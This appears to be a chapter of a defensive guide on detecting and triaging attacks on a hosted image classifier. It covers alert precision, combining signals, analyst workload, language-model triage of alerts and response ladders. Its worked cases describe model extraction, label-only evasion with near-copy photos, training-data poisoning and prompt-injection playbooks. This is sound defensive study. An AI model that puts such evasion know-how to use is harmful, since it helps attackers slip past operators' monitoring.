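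The order of the scores matters too. Over five versions of one request, an attacker's prompts might score 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.58. The service blocks the first two, the next two are near misses, and the last doesn't stand out. The last prompt is the most likely to have worked, but an analyst who reviewed only the flagged prompts would never read it. The operator should keep the whole series, together with the answers, and run the output classifier again on the final answer. If that answer contains nothing harmful, the series may have come from a legitimate user, such as a nurse, who reworded a wrongly blocked question until it got through.

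Operators need to count near misses for prompt injection by page, document or sender rather than by account, because the account holder is usually the victim. If forty customers' assistants each produce one near miss when they read the same web page, counts by account won't reveal the pattern.

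## Weighing the signals against false alarms

Honest accounts also produce every signal described so far, so an operator has to decide which alerts a person should review. This is hard mainly because attackers are rare, so even a rule that looks accurate in a test can produce more than fifty false alerts for every real one.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 4 of the photo company's 20,000 accounts are hostile on a given day, and a rule has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, the rule flags 3.6 hostile accounts and 200 honest ones, so its precision is under 2%.

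For the general formula, let $\pi$ be the share of accounts that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Out of $N$ accounts, the rule flags $d\pi N$ hostile ones and $f(1-\pi)N$ honest ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
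|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 200 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 4 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 3.6 | 2 | 64% |

The company has about 5,000 honest accounts for every hostile one, so a rule's precision depends far more on its false-alarm rate than on its detection rate. Catching every attacker barely changes the precision, and a rule that misses half of them can still be precise if it rarely flags honest accounts.

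Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare its target is. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector with 100 false alarms a day would have a precision of about 2% even if it caught both intrusions. To reach 66%, it could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 events.

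Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He based that estimate on research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had tested this on security staff. The photo company's rule would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.018% to keep false alerts down to half of the total.

A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. If a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts each day, and the days are independent, an honest account has a 31% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. A rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of photos gives the company 2,000 false alerts a day.

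### Combining signals with likelihood ratios

The company can raise precision by requiring more than one kind of evidence. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, the share of hostile accounts that show it divided by the share of honest accounts that do.

| Signal | Hostile accounts | Honest accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query volume far above the baseline | 90% | 1% | 90 |
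| Skewed label counts | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Membership of a recent burst of sign-ups | 60% | 5% | 12 |

Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an account is hostile ($A$) rather than honest ($H$) once the company has seen signals $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. If the signals are independent within each group, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(A \mid s_1,s_2,s_3)}{P(H \mid s_1,s_2,s_3)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(s_1 \mid A)}{P(s_1 \mid H)} \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid A)}{P(s_2 \mid H)} \times \frac{P(s_3 \mid A)}{P(s_3 \mid H)}$$

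The odds start at about 1 to 5,000. The three ratios multiply to 37,800, which brings the odds to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

Counting accounts gives the same answer. On an average day, 1.5 of the 4 hostile accounts and 0.2 honest accounts would show all three signals. But a rule that required all three would miss 62% of the hostile accounts. The company would do better to score every account, because a missing signal is also evidence. For example, 40% of hostile accounts and 95% of honest ones don't belong to a sign-up burst, so the absence of that signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.42.

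| Signals present | Probability that the account is hostile | Hostile accounts a day | Honest accounts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Volume and labels | 21% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Volume and sign-up burst | 6% | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Labels and sign-up burst | 0.8% | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Volume only | 0.2% | 0.4 | 186 |

Someone who checked the accounts in the top three rows would look at about 17 a day and find 3.2 of the 4 attackers. Using the volume rule alone would find slightly more, 3.6, but would require checking 204 accounts.

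### When the signals go together

These figures are too optimistic, because the signals probably aren't independent among honest accounts. A marketplace that has just joined the photo service may produce all three signals by opening several accounts at once, uploading its whole back catalogue and including many listings that nobody has moderated yet.

Suppose the logs show that 20% of honest accounts with unusual volume also have skewed labels, instead of 2%, and that 25% of the honest accounts with both belong to a sign-up burst, instead of 5%. The ratio for each further signal should compare only accounts that already show the earlier ones:

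$$\frac{0.9}{0.01} \times \frac{0.7}{0.2} \times \frac{0.6}{0.25} = 90 \times 3.5 \times 2.4 = 756$$

The probability falls from 88% to 13%. About 10 honest accounts a day now show all three signals, where the independent version predicted one every five days. (The calculation still treats the signals as independent among attackers, who are usually too few for anyone to check.)

Two rules that count the same burst of queries, one by the hour and one by the day, are an extreme case of overlap. If each has a ratio of 90, multiplying them gives 8,100, although the second rule adds almost no evidence. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that a single attack step often triggers several detection rules at once. This makes evasion harder, as they point out, but it also makes multiplied ratios too large.

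The most direct correction is to count how often honest accounts show each combination, as in the example. The company has plenty of honest accounts to count. But a good share of the accounts that show a very rare combination may belong to attackers, so someone has to investigate those accounts before treating them as honest.

If there is too little data for that, the company can group signals that have a common cause and use only the largest ratio from each group. With all three signals in one group, the ratio is 90 and the probability is 1.8%, which is too low but won't get an honest customer banned. A company with many confirmed attacks can instead use logistic regression, which estimates each signal's weight from past cases, but few companies have caught enough people copying their models to do this.

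Some systems avoid estimating probabilities at all. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives each account or device a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, and updates it whenever a rule fires:

$$r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{s}{1+n/10}$$

Here $s$ is the signal's score and $n$ is how often its rule fires each day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires 10 times a day, but only 0.04 if it fires 200 times. Two signals with weights of 0.4 bring the risk to 0.64. This weighting keeps noisy rules from dominating, but two rules that fire on the same burst still both raise the risk.

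Whichever method the company uses, it should check that the scores are calibrated, which means that roughly one in five accounts with a score of about 20% should turn out to be hostile. Uetz and colleagues measure calibration separately from ranking, because scores can put alerts in the right order without being correct probabilities. Overconfident scores do a lot of harm if the company automatically blocks every account above 80%, but little if analysts only use them to decide what to read first.

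### Thresholds from analysts' time

An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each account and has six hours a day for alerts can check 18. The volume rule's 204 alerts would keep eleven such analysts busy. With only one, 91% of the alerts would get no decision. The research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this share the uninvestigated rate. An analyst who picked 18 of the 204 at random would find an attacker about once every three days.

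The number of alerts that analysts can handle, $B$, therefore sets a limit on the false-alarm rate:

$$f \le \frac{B - d\pi N}{(1-\pi)N}$$

With $B = 18$ and a detection rate of 90%, the limit is 0.07%. With a fixed threshold, the number of alerts still varies from day to day. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 17 a day, more than 18 will arrive on about a third of days. Uetz and colleagues suggest ranking the alerts and reviewing them from the top until time runs out.

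A test on eight sets of alerts combined five kinds of evidence: the severity of the rule that fired, how many alerts the same machine had recently produced, how many different rules had fired on it, how rare the alert was, and how irregular its timing was. A weighted average of all five ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, against 72% for severity alone. In one set, which had 44 real alerts and 9,142 false ones, an analyst who read only the top-ranked tenth would have seen 43 of the real alerts using the combined score and about 29 using severity alone. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network, although the method did as well there as on the others.

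Uetz and colleagues found that the best single kind of evidence was the number of different rules that had fired within an hour. They also tested whether rare alerts are suspicious in themselves, and rarity did no better than chance. This need not conflict with Canale's use of rarity, which is to discount noisy rules.

Canale judges detectors by the share of attacks they find within ten false alerts a day. In a simulation of a large company's systems with 26 types of attack, simple signature rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. With a limit of 100 false alerts a day, the same rules found 1%. Weighting signals by rarity and adding them up found 49% within ten false alerts a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold and the limit stayed the same, the share of attacks found fell by half. The detectors did much worse on a set of real login records, finding a test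 team's intrusions within the limit only once.

Roelofs et al. (2024) report a better result from a real company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model combined many weak alerts and found all 592 attacks in the test, with 2 false positives. This result may not carry over to a model service, which usually has far fewer confirmed attacks to learn from.

### Thresholds from costs

Analysts' time sets only an upper limit on how many alerts the company should check. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that a missed attack and a needless investigation do different amounts of harm, so the alert threshold should depend on both.

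Suppose that checking an account costs $30 of an analyst's time, and that finding an attacker prevents an average loss of $6,000. Checking an account is worthwhile if the probability that it is hostile exceeds 30/6,000, or 0.5%. Blocking is different, because it only does damage when the customer is honest. If $C_M$ is the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of wrongly blocking someone, the company should block when

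$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

With $C_F$ at $2,000 in lost business, the threshold is 25%. An account that shows all three signals has a probability of 13% after the correction for dependence, so the company should investigate it but not block it yet.

The same arithmetic can show whether to hire another analyst. In the table of combinations, which assumes independence, the accounts with skewed labels and a sign-up burst have a probability of 0.8%, just above the 0.5% threshold. Checking all 20 of them would cost about $600 a day and prevent about $1,000 in losses. The first analyst has no time left for them, so a second would be worth paying for. The answer depends heavily on the estimated loss, though, and few companies know the cost of a copied model to within a factor of ten. If a miss cost $60,000, even the 186 accounts whose only signal is unusual volume would be worth checking.

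Waiting for more evidence is another way to avoid false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting time, because acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. For the photo company, a second day of unusual volume would be strong evidence if the days were independent, but they aren't, because an honest customer can take several days to upload a back catalogue. If half of the honest accounts flagged today will be flagged again tomorrow, the second day's ratio is only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Waiting the extra day also lets the handbag seller collect another 17,000 labels.

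### Different thresholds for precursors and indicators

The $6,000 in the cost calculation assumes that finding the attacker prevents the whole loss, which depends on when the alert arrives. Let $L$ be the loss from a completed attack, $v$ the share of it that the company can still prevent and $c$ the cost of a check. A check is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{vL}$$

A precursor comes before the harm, so $v$ is close to 1 and the threshold stays near 0.5%. By the time the model has labelled an altered handbag "permitted", the listing may already be online. If only a tenth of the loss is still preventable, the threshold for that indicator is 5%. The company can therefore justify checking precursors on weaker evidence. The higher threshold for late indicators is rarely a problem, because forty near-copies of a photo followed by a changed label are much stronger evidence than a new account.

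The lower threshold applies only to checks that don't hurt the customer. If the only evidence against an account is that it was opened during a sign-up burst, the probability that it is hostile is 0.24%. That is about a hundredth of what the company would need to block the account, and too low to justify 20 minutes of an analyst's time on each one. However, if 200 accounts were opened together and share a payment card, one check covers them all, and it is worthwhile if there is a 0.5% chance that the group is hostile.

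A precursor should also reduce the amount of later evidence the company needs. Unusual volume alone brings an ordinary account to 1.8%. If the account also comes from a sign-up burst, and the two signals are independent, the figure rises to 18%. The company therefore has to keep the precursor on record long enough to combine it with later signals. Canale's risk scores lose half their value every six hours. That may work for detecting an intruder moving through a network, but it would erase the evidence about accounts that an attacker opened fifty days before using them.

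The handbag seller's burst of queries is both an indicator of extraction and a precursor of evasion, so the company should use the lower of the two thresholds. Here that is the evasion threshold, because the company can still prevent all of the fraud.

### How many alerts analysts receive

The evidence on analysts' workload comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts, and mostly concerns ordinary networks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. One participant found one real threat in every 100 alerts they investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

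The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' *99% False Positives* is one interviewee's estimate. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites it as a measured false-positive rate, next to industry estimates of 40% to 45%. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most false positives are "benign triggers", where the rule works correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a folding table whose name matched a database command, so every sale raised an alert for an attack on the database. Nobody could switch the rule off, because real attackers use the same command. Most false alerts about models are probably benign triggers too. For example, a marketplace may send far more photos than usual because it is uploading its back catalogue.

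Analysts also have their own reasons to forward doubtful alerts. Some who worked for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they forwarded such alerts to avoid looking incompetent or being fined. The customer then pays for the needless investigation, so the threshold for forwarding an alert drifts lower than the company's own costs would justify.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a US supercomputing facility with a security team of nine. The facility's network monitor produced 115 million alerts in four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. Despite the number of alerts, the team could not have found 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period from them.

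One attack in 2021 produced about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them for login attempts from the same hijacked server. Counting alerts therefore makes the workload look larger than it is. The photo company should open one case per account or group of accounts and add later alerts to that case.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives much lower figures, about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest, but warns that no standard benchmark exists. The supercomputing centre's figures include alerts that a router handled automatically by blocking the sender, which probably explains part of the gap.

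More human review can reduce false alarms, but it can also lower the detection rate, because people miss attacks too. In a simple model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they look at. When they go from reviewing 12% of alerts to all of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate falls from 97% to 89%.

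### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors, which learn normal behaviour and flag everything else, while operators used so few. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training data than at finding something new. Mistakes are also unusually damaging in security, where every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas a bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm.

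They also described a "semantic gap" between an unusual event and a harmful one. An anomaly detector can flag a change in the behaviour of one of the photo company's accounts, but someone still has to find out why it changed. Normal traffic varies enormously, and there is little realistic public data for testing. Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, sum up the problem by saying that real traffic conflicts with machine learning's usual assumptions that every class is known, the data doesn't change and the classes are of similar size.

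Their results show progress since then, but part of the objection still holds. They trained classifiers to recognise attacks on a test website. The F1 score (an average of precision and detection rate) was about 0.71 without any history, and about 0.95 or more when the classifiers were also given the last 30 events from the same address. But when new types of attack appeared, the deployed system's score fell from 0.91 to 0.47, and full retraining brought it back only to 0.81. The researchers call their main results an upper bound because each type of attack came from a single session.

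Sommer and Paxson accepted machine learning but advised researchers to choose a narrow target and understand the threat first. A detector for near-copies of one photo fits this advice, while a general score for "unusual accounts" doesn't. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) makes a related criticism of systems that sort alerts afterwards, calling them "end of pipe" solutions to a problem that starts with unspecific rules. If one rule causes half of the photo company's false alerts, rewriting that rule will probably help more than sorting the alerts better.

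### Triage by AI models

Language models can partly bridge the semantic gap by looking up the context of an alert and judging whether it has an innocent explanation. On the photo service, a model could read the customer's announcement of a bulk upload, look at a few of the photos and close the alert.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an early exercise on a simulated network in which an AI assistant cut the share of false positives from 70% to 35%. Later studies also measured how many attacks the models dismissed. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave several models two small sets of alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) used 794 cases to test an agent that investigates incidents. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent with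 their own design, AIDA. Canale put language models at the end of the simulated detection pipeline.

| Study and system | Attacks or attack alerts wrongly closed | False alerts correctly closed |
|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | 1 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| *SIR-Bench* agent | 3% | 73% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common designs | 40% to 70% | 93% or more |
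| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 3% | About 99% |
| Canale, model without restrictions | 31% to 44% | 90% |

The five common designs in the study by Tsegai and colleagues often failed by treating an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30% when they found something. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones.

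AIDA requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on, since a closed alert may never be reviewed again. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. A model can close an alert only if it has positive evidence of an innocent cause or has searched thoroughly enough. The main tests used GPT-4.1, which was already old. A small open model did nearly as well with the same design, so the design seems to matter more than the model.

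The test was easier than it looks, however. Two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones, so escalating only the alerts from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the sample, a far larger share than most operators would see.

Canale limited what the model may decide. A fixed policy sends every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more to a person, and the model can close the others only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated runs with Gemini 4, the pipeline found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alerts a day, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new runs, the pipeline found 57%, and the model closed four attacks. The pipeline found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, the weakness that Sommer and Paxson described.

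Whether this kind of triage helps the photo company depends on the rules that come before it. Suppose an unrestricted model with Canale's error rates screens the volume rule's 204 alerts. It leaves about 20 false alerts and 2.0 to 2.5 real ones. An analyst with time for 18 alerts a day would find between 1.6 and 2 attackers a day, instead of one every three days without the model. But if the company has already combined its signals and ranked the accounts, the analyst can read all 17 accounts at the top of the list. The model would then save a few hours but discard at least one of the 3.2 attackers among those accounts.

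If the company does let a model close alerts, a person should reread a random sample of them. At these error rates, the model would close about 180 alerts a day from the volume rule, and one or two of those would be real attacks. Someone who reread five a day would find a wrongly closed attack about once a month.

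## Responding to a precursor and to an indicator

An alert points an analyst to an account or group of accounts that may be hostile. The analyst then finds out what happened and chooses a response that would stop the likely attack without doing much harm if the customer is honest. For a precursor, that usually means a small, reversible step, because no attack has happened yet. An indicator can justify suspending the account or changing the model.

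### From alert to decision

1. Confirm that the log is sound.
2. Pull the account's history and its linked accounts.
3. Check the innocent explanations.
4. Decide which attack fits.
5. Act.
6. Keep the evidence.

The analyst checks the log first because a fault in it can look like an attack. If a server writes every record twice, an account's 300 photos appear as 600. The analyst can verify the hash chain, look for duplicates and compare the number of records with the customer's bill, which a different system calculates. Wrong clocks can also mislead the analyst. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* gives the example of three logs that put one attack at 12:07:01, 12:10:35 and 11:07:06. On the photo service, if the sign-up server's clock is an hour fast, new accounts will seem to send photos before they were created.

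In the second step, the analyst compares the account's current activity with its past activity and looks for the same signs on accounts that share its card, device or network. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced the 2012 guide, warns that a superficial search of other possible targets can let an incident continue there unnoticed.

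The 2025 guide also tells organisations to consider known false positives before they declare an incident. The photo company should keep a searchable list of closed cases and their causes, such as last November's back-catalogue upload. Asking the customer about the activity is often quicker, but it warns the attacker if there is one.

What the company can still prevent depends on the type of attack. The handbag seller's burst of queries is consistent with both model extraction and preparation for later evasion, so the analyst should record both possibilities. Identifying the attacker matters less. NIST's 2012 guide warns that this can be slow and futile, and the company can suspend an account without knowing its owner's real name. The main exception is a case that may go to court.

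Keeping the evidence is last on the list, but it has to start when the analyst opens the case, because the photo company deletes most photos after seven days. The handbag seller's 50,000 photos take up only 10 GB. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents puts containment first, with the investigation running in parallel. These recommendations conflict if copying takes hours, as it may with a server's disks. On the photo service, the analyst can stop the deletion in seconds and then act.

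The evidence should include the model's version and exact answers, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently next time. NIST's 2012 guide advises incident handlers to record facts, not opinions, and to work in pairs where possible, with one person taking notes while the other does the technical work.

### A ladder of responses

Each response has its own threshold. It comes from the earlier formula for blocking an account, except that most responses prevent only a share $v$ of the loss $L$. If a response costs the company $C$ when the customer is honest, it is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the account is hostile satisfies

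$$p > \frac{C}{C + vL}$$

With the $6,000 loss used earlier and some illustrative costs, the photo company gets this ladder:

| Response | Suits | Cost if the customer is honest | Share of loss prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log more closely and keep all photos | Any precursor | Almost nothing | None by itself | Any case worth opening |
| Identity check | Sign-up bursts, logins from new networks | $15 | 30% | 0.8% |
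| Slower limit | Sign-up bursts, unusual volume | $30 | 50% | 1.0% |
| One-day suspension | Extraction or evasion under way | $300 | 80% | 5.9% |
| Closing the account | A confirmed attack | $2,000 | 100% | 25% |

When the company slows accounts down, it should set each account's limit relative to its usual volume. A flat limit of 500 photos a day would extend the handbag seller's copying from three days to 100 days, but a marketplace that sends 8,000 photos a day would have to wait 16 days for one day's answers.

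Other responses change what the model returns or learns, and each works against only some attacks. Withholding confidence scores, for example, greatly slows evasion but does little against extraction.

If the company suspects poisoning, it can set aside corrections from the suspicious accounts and retrain on the rest. This is a small enough step to take in response to a precursor. If it can't tell which corrections are bad, it can halt retraining, though the model will then fall behind on new kinds of banned goods. If a poisoned model is already running, the company can return to an earlier version, but it loses what the model has since learned from honest customers. An attacker who has made a few corrections a week for three months could force the company to go back 13 versions. Going back is little use against evasion, because the older model probably makes many of the same mistakes.

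With prompt injection, the account holder may be the victim, so suspending the account can hurt the wrong person. In one of CoSAI's sample playbooks (step-by-step plans for responding to a particular attack), the response depends on where the injected text came from. The operator suspends the session if a user typed the text, filters or removes the page's content if it came from a web page, and takes an AI agent offline if the text was in the agent's configuration.

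### Acting early or watching

An attacker who is blocked learns that the company noticed something, and often what it noticed. If the company has found 50 accounts from a campaign of 200, each sending 500 photos a day, banning them now denies the attacker 25,000 labels a day. But the attacker can work out what the banned accounts had in common and avoid it next time. If the company waits two days and finds 180 of the accounts, the attacker gets 50,000 labels that the earlier ban would have blocked, but the larger ban then blocks 90,000 a day. The larger ban makes up for the delay within a day, unless the attacker has finished by then or replaces the accounts quickly.

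OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts together, removing thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's own description of its defences.

Watching a campaign can also teach a company how it works. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the process from data collection to launch. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the campaign's 13 million queries came after it noticed, so outsiders can't judge how much MiniMax gained while Anthropic watched.

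NIST's 2012 guide calls delayed containment dangerous. It allows an organisation to watch an intruder only in a sandbox, an isolated system where the intruder can do no harm, and only after talking to its lawyers. The 2025 guide is less strict and recommends balancing a quick recovery against the need to observe. The 2012 warning applies less directly to an extraction account, because the account is not a compromised server from which someone can attack others. It still applies if the account is stolen, because the owner may be paying for the attacker's queries.

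A company that decides to watch should set a limit beforehand, such as 24 hours or 20,000 more labels, whichever comes first. The right limit depends on the attack. Evasion allows almost no waiting, because a single altered photo can do the damage. Corrections submitted to poison the model do no harm until the weekly retraining, so the company can quietly set them aside and watch for days. The attacker sees nothing unusual until the new model appears.

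Giving suspected attackers worse answers instead of blocking them, as some operators consider doing, is a poor choice for the photo company. Suppose it wrongly suspects a marketplace that sends 8,000 photos a day, 160 of them of banned goods, and swaps "permitted" and "prohibited" in 5% of its answers. Each day, about 8 banned items would go online, and the marketplace would block about 392 legitimate listings. The marketplace wouldn't know there was anything to appeal. A serious attacker might notice the wrong answers, because distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI.

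Giving everyone less detail avoids singling out honest customers by mistake, but those customers lose the detail too. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. According to 新智元, OpenAI found in cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic had in coding tests, that a model trained on such summaries generally learns less than one trained on the full reasoning.

### Appeals and reinstatement

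The thresholds in the ladder are so low that many of the affected accounts will belong to honest customers. The company would suspend every account with a probability of exactly 5.9%, though only about one in 17 of them is hostile. Of the accounts closed at a probability of 25%, three in four would belong to honest customers. The formula also includes only the company's losses, not those of a shop that can't list its goods. The company could reasonably require much stronger evidence before closing an account permanently.

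A suspension should end automatically after a day unless someone renews it. The notice should give the general reason, such as "unusual volume", and explain how to appeal, without revealing the rule or its threshold. Someone other than the original analyst should decide the appeal, with access to the same evidence. If the account was suspended because of its links to other accounts, the reviewer has to check the link itself. For example, a customer who bought a used laptop from an attacker can't explain the attacker's queries but may be able to show a receipt for the laptop.

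When the company reinstates the account, it should also restore the old limits, return any honest corrections to the training data, delete evidence it no longer needs and add the case to its list of known false positives. If it has warned other companies about the account, it has to correct the warning. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), asks organisations to agree on procedures for such corrections before they start sharing warnings.

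### What the published frameworks cover

| Guidance | Signs | Responses | Main gap for the photo service |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Log fields such as token use, processing time and confidence; known injection templates | Rate limits, blocking, isolating components, earlier model versions | No playbook for extraction, evasion of a classifier or membership inference |
| AI Safety Institute | Mostly "anomalies" in inputs, outputs and data | Switching models, removing bad training data, retraining | Few concrete log events and no thresholds |
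| Microsoft | Odd outputs, more user reports, shifts in classifier scores, changed behaviour after an update | Filters and restrictions in the first hour, then broader fixes | Little that would reveal extraction |

CoSAI's framework is the most concrete of the three, but its six sample playbooks vary in quality. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, stolen cloud credentials and three attacks on the memory or documents that a language model uses. In its announcement, CoSAI (2025) says that every playbook includes containment and recovery, but the one for poisoned training data has neither and ends after a scan and a human review of the results. The scan flags any record with an anomaly score above 0.85, but the playbook doesn't define the score, so another team couldn't reuse the threshold. CoSAI also lists extraction, evasion and membership inference among the incidents teams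 should expect.

The AI Safety Institute's book is openly conceptual. Its most useful principle is to contain the smallest possible unit, such as one data source instead of the whole service. In one fictional scenario, mislabelled data gets into a model's training. A company with full training records finds the bad data and restores the model, while one without them can't establish the cause and suspends its use of AI. The book also proposes an AI that diagnoses and contains incidents before anyone intervenes. It makes no mistakes in the book's three scenarios, which is optimistic given how often the triage models in published tests dismissed real attacks.

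Microsoft's list of signs suits models that produce harmful content, but it would probably miss someone copying a model, because the model's answers during an extraction are normal. One unnecessary escalation is a minor problem, as Microsoft says, but a team that escalated all 204 of the volume rule's daily alerts would have no time for anything else.

The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the US agency CISA and its partners published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and one another. An operator can use it when deciding what to report, but it isn't a guide to writing detection rules.

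### Sixty sign-ups and no queries

The photo service normally gains 40 accounts a day. On a Thursday, 60 accounts open between 14:00 and 15:00, and none of them has sent a photo. The analyst confirms that the account numbers and email addresses are all different, so the sign-up form didn't record one customer repeatedly. All 60 accounts share a payment card that no older account uses. Nobody in sales knows of a new agency or large customer.

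The burst could be a precursor of extraction, evasion or poisoning, or an agency could be setting up its clients. Suppose that of the last 40 bursts like this, one turned out to be hostile. That gives a probability of 2.5%, which justifies an identity check and a slower limit, but not a suspension. The company can treat the group as one customer and take four steps:

- Ask the cardholder for proof of identity and a list of clients.
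- Limit the group to 6,000 photos a day, which is normal for 60 average accounts.
- Keep all the photos that the accounts send.
- Leave their corrections out of the weekly retraining for now.

If each account could send 500 photos a day, the group could collect 50,000 labels in under two days. Under the combined limit, it would need more than eight days, and an honest agency would probably never reach that limit.

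Whether and how the customer replies is also evidence. Suppose 80% of attackers but only 10% of honest customers fail to answer within a week. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of an attack to 17%. That is high enough to suspend the accounts until someone answers, but not to close them. If 20% of attackers and 90% of honest customers send convincing documents, such a reply instead lowers the probability to about 0.6%. The company can then remove the limit and register the accounts as one organisation.

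With only one hostile burst in 40, the true share of hostile bursts could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 13%. This uncertainty is another reason to choose steps that the company can undo. If the accounts stay idle, the company should keep the note about the burst on their records, because an attacker may be saving the accounts for later.

### Sixty prohibited labels in 400 queries

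A shop's account has sent 400 photos in four days, and 60 of them received a prohibited label, where the company would expect 8. About 200 honest accounts and about 3 hostile ones could have a count this high, so the probability that this account is hostile, based on the count alone, is 1.4%. That is high enough to justify investigating the account, but not suspending it.

The number of queries matches the bill. Last week's model gives nearly the same labels, so the retraining didn't cause the change. Over the previous eleven months, about 2% of the shop's photos received a prohibited label. Of the 60 new prohibited labels, 55 are "counterfeit". The similarity fingerprints show that 108 of the 400 photos are versions of one handbag, with changes too small to notice. The model labelled half of these "counterfeit" and half "permitted".

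A moderation team would have sent photos of many different items. A seller trying to fix a wrongly rejected photo might send a dozen versions, with visible changes such as a new crop. A series of photos that repeatedly crosses the line between two labels fits a label-only evasion attack much better. If half of hostile accounts and one in 1,000 honest ones with this many prohibited labels showed such a series, the likelihood ratio would be 500, and the probability that the account is hostile would rise to about 88%.

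The company should suspend the account immediately but not close it yet, because someone may have stolen the shop's login. The analyst can check whether someone used the account from a new network, and contact the owner using contact details saved before the attack. If the account belonged to a marketplace that sends seller numbers, the company could block only the seller responsible.

Suspending the account doesn't stop the attacker from uploading the finished photo through another account. Following Microsoft's three stages, the company can send any photo that resembles the handbag to a person for review within the first hour. Over the next 24 hours, it can search the fingerprints from the past 180 days for other versions and warn any marketplace that received one. The "permitted" versions need the most attention, especially the latest, because the attacker was probably moving closer to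 a normal-looking photo of the bag.

The lasting fix is to add the altered photos to the training data with the correct label, and to test the new model on similar alterations of other bags. Microsoft calls block lists a losing proposition as a permanent solution, and here the attacker could start again with a different handbag. The company should therefore keep watching for new series of near-copies for several weeks after retraining.

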